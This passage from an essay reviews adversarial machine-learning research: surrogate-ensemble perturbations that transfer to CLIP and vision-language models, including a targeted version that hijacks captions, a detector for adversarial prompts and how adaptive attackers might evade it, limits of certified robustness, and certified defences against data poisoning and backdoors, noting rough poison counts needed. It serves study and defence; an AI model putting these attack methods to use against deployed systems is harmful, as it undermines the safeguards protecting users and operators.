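An attacker without access to a target model can't calculate how to raise its loss, but can use surrogates, which are public models that resemble the target. A perturbation that misleads many different surrogates probably exploits something they have in common, and the target may have it too. CLIP is well suited to this because developers have released dozens of versions. The team searched for a perturbation that makes a picture's embedding as different as possible from the original, on average over the surrogates. To save computing time, they used only a few surrogates at each step and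 favoured those that the perturbation fooled least.

They measured the damage by the relative performance loss:

(score on clean pictures − score on altered pictures) / score on clean pictures

A fall in accuracy from 70% to 17% is a relative loss of 53/70, or 76%. The paper calls this loss an attack success rate, but it is not the share of pictures on which the attack works. It tends to stay below 100% because even guessing gets some answers right. On a ten-class task, for example, a fall from 90% to the 10% expected from guessing is a loss of 89%.

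With 64 surrogates, the method caused an average loss of 75.6% across eight image datasets and nine CLIP encoders that were not among the surrogates, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier method. The loss was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with 16 and 73.6% with 32, so most of the gain came from the first 16. The larger collections also contained larger models, so the number of surrogates may not explain all of the later rise.

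The nine encoders were new to the attack, but four of them had been trained on datasets, such as LAION-2B, that at least one of the 64 surrogates had also used. OpenAI trained the other five on a collection that none of the surrogates used.

The team also tried the perturbation on vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model so that users can ask about a picture. The table gives the relative performance loss in per cent with 64 surrogates. MSCOCO and Flickr30k test captioning, and OK-VQA and VizWiz test question answering.

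| Model | MSCOCO | Flickr30k | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA-7B | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |

BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of image encoder, as do OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, yet the attack reduced their performance on MSCOCO captions by widely different amounts, so the rest of the system evidently matters. Using more surrogates did not always strengthen the attack. On VizWiz, all four models lost less performance with 64 surrogates than with 32, and an older attack did more damage to MiniGPT-4, reducing its performance by 8.7%.

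These models are small by current standards, with language models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The paper has no results for commercial systems or for models released since, so it doesn't show that the perturbation would work on the models most people now use.

In a targeted version, the attacker chooses a text, and the perturbation is designed to make encoders match every picture to it. When the text was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a city skyline as "A shark is flying over a city." In classification tests with ten such texts, the nine encoders chose the attacker's text for 80.4% of pictures on average. Huang and colleagues compare the perturbation to a backdoor trigger that needs no poisoned data.

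Adversarial training helped against the original L∞ perturbation. Two CLIP encoders trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 2/255 lost only 13.4% and 6.6%, even though the perturbation was six times that size. They lost 58.3% and 27.0% against L2 perturbations, and about 96% against a visible patch. The team penalised large L2 perturbations and patches but set no firm limit on their size, so these losses aren't directly comparable with the L∞ figures. They still show that training against one kind of change gives little assurance about others.

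### Turning prompts into geometry

*CurvaLID* (2025), by Canaan Yung, Hanxun Huang, Erfani and Christopher Leckie, all of Melbourne, applied similar ideas to adversarial prompts, which are texts written to make a language model produce harmful or incorrect output. The detector screens a prompt before it reaches the language model, so it can work with any model.

The detector first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that places the word in a high-dimensional space. A small network then learns to identify which of four collections of ordinary prompts a text came from. Near its end, this network represents the whole prompt as one vector, and the detector computes the LID around it. The average LID was 3.5 for ordinary prompts and 19.5 for adversarial ones. Applying LID to individual words had not worked, because a word's nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words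 such as "the".

The second measure treats the prompt as a path from word to word and asks how sharply it turns. For two consecutive word vectors u and v at an angle θ, taken from inside the small network, the curvature is

θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖)

If both vectors have length 2 and the angle between them is 60 degrees, or 1.05 radians, the curvature is 1.05. Doubling both lengths doubles the curvature. Ordinary curvature divides the change of direction by the distance travelled, but the denominator in this measure is based on the team's hypothesis that longer vectors carry more meaning. Average curvature was at least 30% higher for adversarial prompts.

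The detector correctly classified 99.2% of 2,519 prompts from eight collections. It caught every adversarial prompt and wrongly blocked 1.6% of the ordinary ones. Most of this accuracy came from LID, which reached 95.8% on its own. When the team trained the detector without adversarial prompts, accuracy fell to about 91%, and one version missed 16% of the attacks.

The detector may partly be recognising which collection a prompt came from, because its network learns what four ordinary collections look like and the adversarial prompts all come from other collections. When the team trained it on two of the ordinary collections and tested it on the other two, it wrongly blocked about 6% of ordinary prompts. A test in nine other languages has the same problem. The detector scored 99.4%, but only the adversarial prompts were in other languages, such as Korean and Swahili. The ordinary prompts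 came from the same English collections, so a program that only recognised English could have done as well.

Yung and colleagues did not test the detector against attackers who knew how it worked. They had GPT-4o reorder the words of adversarial prompts, and overall accuracy stayed at 98.4%, but they did not choose the new wording to lower LID or curvature. According to Athalye and colleagues, any evaluation of a defence must include an attack designed around it. Such an attack would be realistic here, because Yung and colleagues have published the detector's code and an attacker could try prompts on a copy before sending them.

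## What a certificate of robustness guarantees

Researchers developed certificates because attackers kept finding ways past ordinary defences. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025; Erfani is the third of four authors) describes this cycle. Defenders used adversarial training to stop attacks that alter the input in a single step, so attackers altered it over several steps. Defenders then tried defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs, and attackers got past that too.

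A certificate replaces the list of known attacks with a limit on size. Within that limit the prediction can't change, however the attacker searches.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for almost any network. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds independent random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and has the network classify them all. The class with the most votes becomes the prediction. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the prediction can't change within an L2 distance of

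r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p₂ is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

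This number comes from the geometry of the noisy copies, which form a cloud centred on the original picture. Changing the picture moves the whole cloud. If 90% of the cloud lies in the winning class, the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, which is a distance of 0.64. An attacker who moves the picture straight towards that boundary has to move it 0.64 before the vote is tied. With any other boundary that gives the same initial vote, the attacker has to move it at least as far.

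In practice the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner, the lower bound on its probability, with 99% confidence, is about 0.88, and the radius shrinks to about 0.58. The certificate applies only to the vote, and the underlying network may still be easy to fool on a single picture without noise. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides more of the picture, so the vote becomes closer.

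Another method, interval bound propagation, doesn't use voting. It calculates the range of values each layer could produce for all permitted changes. But it requires special training, and it takes too much computation to use on complex networks.

### A certified answer can be wrong

The position paper's main argument starts from the definition of the radius, which is how far the input can move before the model's prediction might change. The formula doesn't include the true class, so a model that mistakes a cat for a truck can still receive a valid certificate for "truck".

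An adversarial example also gets a certificate if most of its noisy copies fall into the wrong class. The smallest change that alters its class may then be one that restores the correct class. Someone using the model doesn't know the true class, so they can't tell from the certificate whether an attacker has already altered the picture. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not by itself provide security. *Breaking certified defenses* had already shown in 2020 that large changes to a picture can produce adversarial examples with "spoofed" certificates.

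Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with a probability of 0.75. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives every picture a radius of at least 0.34, even though the classifier is right only one time in ten on ten equally common classes. In experiments, researchers account for this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the prediction is both certified and correct. Calculating it requires the true labels, which nobody has once the model is in use.

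The conclusion goes a little too far. Suppose the model certifies its prediction for a picture with a radius of 0.64. Every picture within that distance gets the same prediction, including the original if an attacker moved it by less than 0.64. An attacker who changed the prediction must therefore have moved the picture by at least 0.64. We can't tell from the certificate whether someone tampered with the picture, but we can rule out successful tampering below that size.

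### Attackers who use another norm

The paper's second theorem concerns attacks whose size is measured differently. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount s gives an L2 size of 55.4 × s, which stays within a radius of 0.64 only if s is below about 0.0115, or roughly 3/255. The X-Transfer perturbation could shift each value by up to 12/255.

The problem gets worse with larger pictures. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the same radius spread evenly across them allows a change of less than half of 1/255 per value, which is smaller than the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Just beyond that limit, the certificate no longer excludes an attack, though this doesn't prove that one exists. Some changes that a person would barely notice, such as a slight rotation, don't fit within such a limit because they can alter many pixel values by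 a lot.

### How a certificate can help an attacker

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues, including Erfani (2023), found that certificates can help attackers find adversarial examples. A certificate guarantees that there are no adversarial examples within a certain radius of an input, so an attacker who knows the radius can search outside it. Once the attacker finds an adversarial example, that example's own certificate shows how far they can move it back towards the original input while the prediction stays wrong. The team's attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%.

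The attack doesn't break a certificate, because every successful example still lies outside the certified radius. On CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.5, the examples were typically 56% further from the original image than the radius. The nearest change of class must lie between these two distances, so the attack also shows how cautious the certificates are. Its advantage looked larger on ImageNet, but it succeeded on only 52 to 63% of the images, compared with 82 to 91% for a standard attack. The team measured the size of the changes only for successful attacks, so part of the advantage may come from failing on harder images.

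Cullen and colleagues advise model owners to keep certificates confidential. Owners must also withhold the class probabilities, because anyone who has those and knows σ can calculate the radius from the formula. Certificates are meant to give assurance, but the people who depend on a prediction would not be allowed to see how secure it is.

### Is a partial guarantee better than none?

In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate which rules out some attacks makes a model safer. But they argue that people will read "guarantee" as complete protection and stop taking other precautions, resulting in "security theatre". They think researchers should worry about this now, even when writing for specialists, because managers without technical training will also see the claims.

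This reply doesn't answer the objection. It is a prediction about how people will behave, and the paper offers no evidence that users of certificates have behaved this way. The closest evidence it cites is research on how people respond to privacy guarantees. If people misunderstand certificates, a clearer description would correct the mistake without giving up the protection, and the paper recommends clearer descriptions.

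The team's 2023 attack supports the view that publishing a certificate can make attacks outside the certified radius easier, because it gives the attacker information that an uncertified model would not. The owner can avoid much of that risk by keeping the certificate private. Even then, the guarantee is useful only if the owner has reason to think that attackers will stay within the certified radius, which few owners can know.

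### Certificates against poisoning

Certificates for inputs take the trained model as given, so an attacker who can alter the training data may be able to weaken those certificates. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack designed to do this for a whole class by making imperceptible changes to correctly labelled training images.

A certificate against poisoning instead proves that the prediction for a particular test picture would be the same if an attacker had altered up to r training examples. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) provided the first guarantee of this kind for individual predictions, against attackers who change labels.

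The easiest version to follow is deep partition aggregation, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi. The defender splits the training set into, say, 100 parts, trains a classifier on each and lets them vote. An attacker who adds one example affects only one part, so at most one vote changes. If the winner leads by 60 votes to 30, then 14 added examples can at worst reduce the lead to 46 to 44, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

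*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023; Erfani is the fourth of five authors) uses differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single example can influence the model. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, caps each example's effect and adds noise. Altering r examples can then change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount. The team trained 500 to 1,000 models this way, had them vote on each test picture, and searched for the largest r at which the winning class was still certain to win.

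On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small training pictures of clothing, the method reached 52.21% certified accuracy for 80 changes. For just over half of the test pictures, the vote was right and no choice of 80 changes to the training set could have altered it. The best earlier method reached 27.23%. The attacker may add, delete or modify examples, with no limit on how much each one changes. However, the paper counts changes by the symmetric difference between the two datasets, which strictly counts a modified example twice, as a deletion and an addition, so 80 changes cover only 40 modified pictures.

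The proof in the 2023 analysis also has a gap. Its calculation depends on the probability that a batch contains at least one altered example, which is about 16% with batches of 128 and 80 altered examples among 60,000. But just over 1% of batches contain two or more altered examples, which together can push the model further than one can. Saxena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* that the analysis doesn't allow for this.

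Correcting the calculation would reduce the number of changes it can certify, so the figure of 80 should not be treated as proved. Saxena and colleagues also developed a tighter calculation method, which gave better results than the 2023 one on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Differential privacy can therefore still support such certificates, though the original figures need revising. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from Erfani's group, extends the approach to systems that learn from records of past decisions.

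### Covering the trigger as well

The 2023 guarantee compares two models' predictions for the same picture, where one model was trained on clean data and the other on altered data. A backdoor attacker also changes the picture, by adding the trigger. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) covers changes to both the training data and the picture in one certificate.

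Rose and Oprea set limits on how many training examples the attacker alters, how far each picture and each label changes, and how far the test picture changes. The defender trains on random samples of the data, with noise added to the pictures and labels, and also adds noise to the test picture. The proof uses f-divergences, a family of measures of the distance between two probability distributions, to bound how much the attack can change the results. Rose and Oprea can calculate the bound for each source of noise separately and combine them, so a new kind of noise or attacker doesn't require a new proof from scratch. They can also show how allowing more of one kind of change leaves less room for another.

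Their attacker can replace training examples but can't add or delete any. That fits split-view poisoning, where the attacker swaps pictures that a dataset already links to, but not an attack that publishes new pages for a web crawler to collect. Liu and colleagues allow for added examples, but their method doesn't also limit the effect of changing the test picture.

### How far this is from web-scale training

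The number of poisoned examples may not be the main obstacle. Backdoors needed about 300 poisoned pictures in CLIP and about 250 documents in language models, well above the 80 changes that the 2023 method certified. But if the batch size and the number of updates stay the same, each example in a dataset ten times larger is ten times less likely to appear in a batch, so the method could certify roughly ten times as many changes. The same share of CC3M's 3 million pairs would be about 4,000.

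The amount of computation required is a greater difficulty. The small CLIP model in the 2025 detection study took about 100 processor-hours to train, so training 500 of them would take about 50,000. Training a leading language model hundreds of times is not feasible. The noise that makes the guarantee possible also lowers accuracy, and lowers it more on complicated data. Liu and colleagues expect their method to suit only systems that are especially sensitive to attack. These certificates also concern a choice among fixed classes, and it is not obvious what prediction should stay the same when a model writes a page of text.

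Saxena and colleagues avoided much of the training by starting with a network that others had already trained on ImageNet, then training it further on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their certificates cover changes to those two small datasets, but not poisoned data in ImageNet, whose pictures came from the web.
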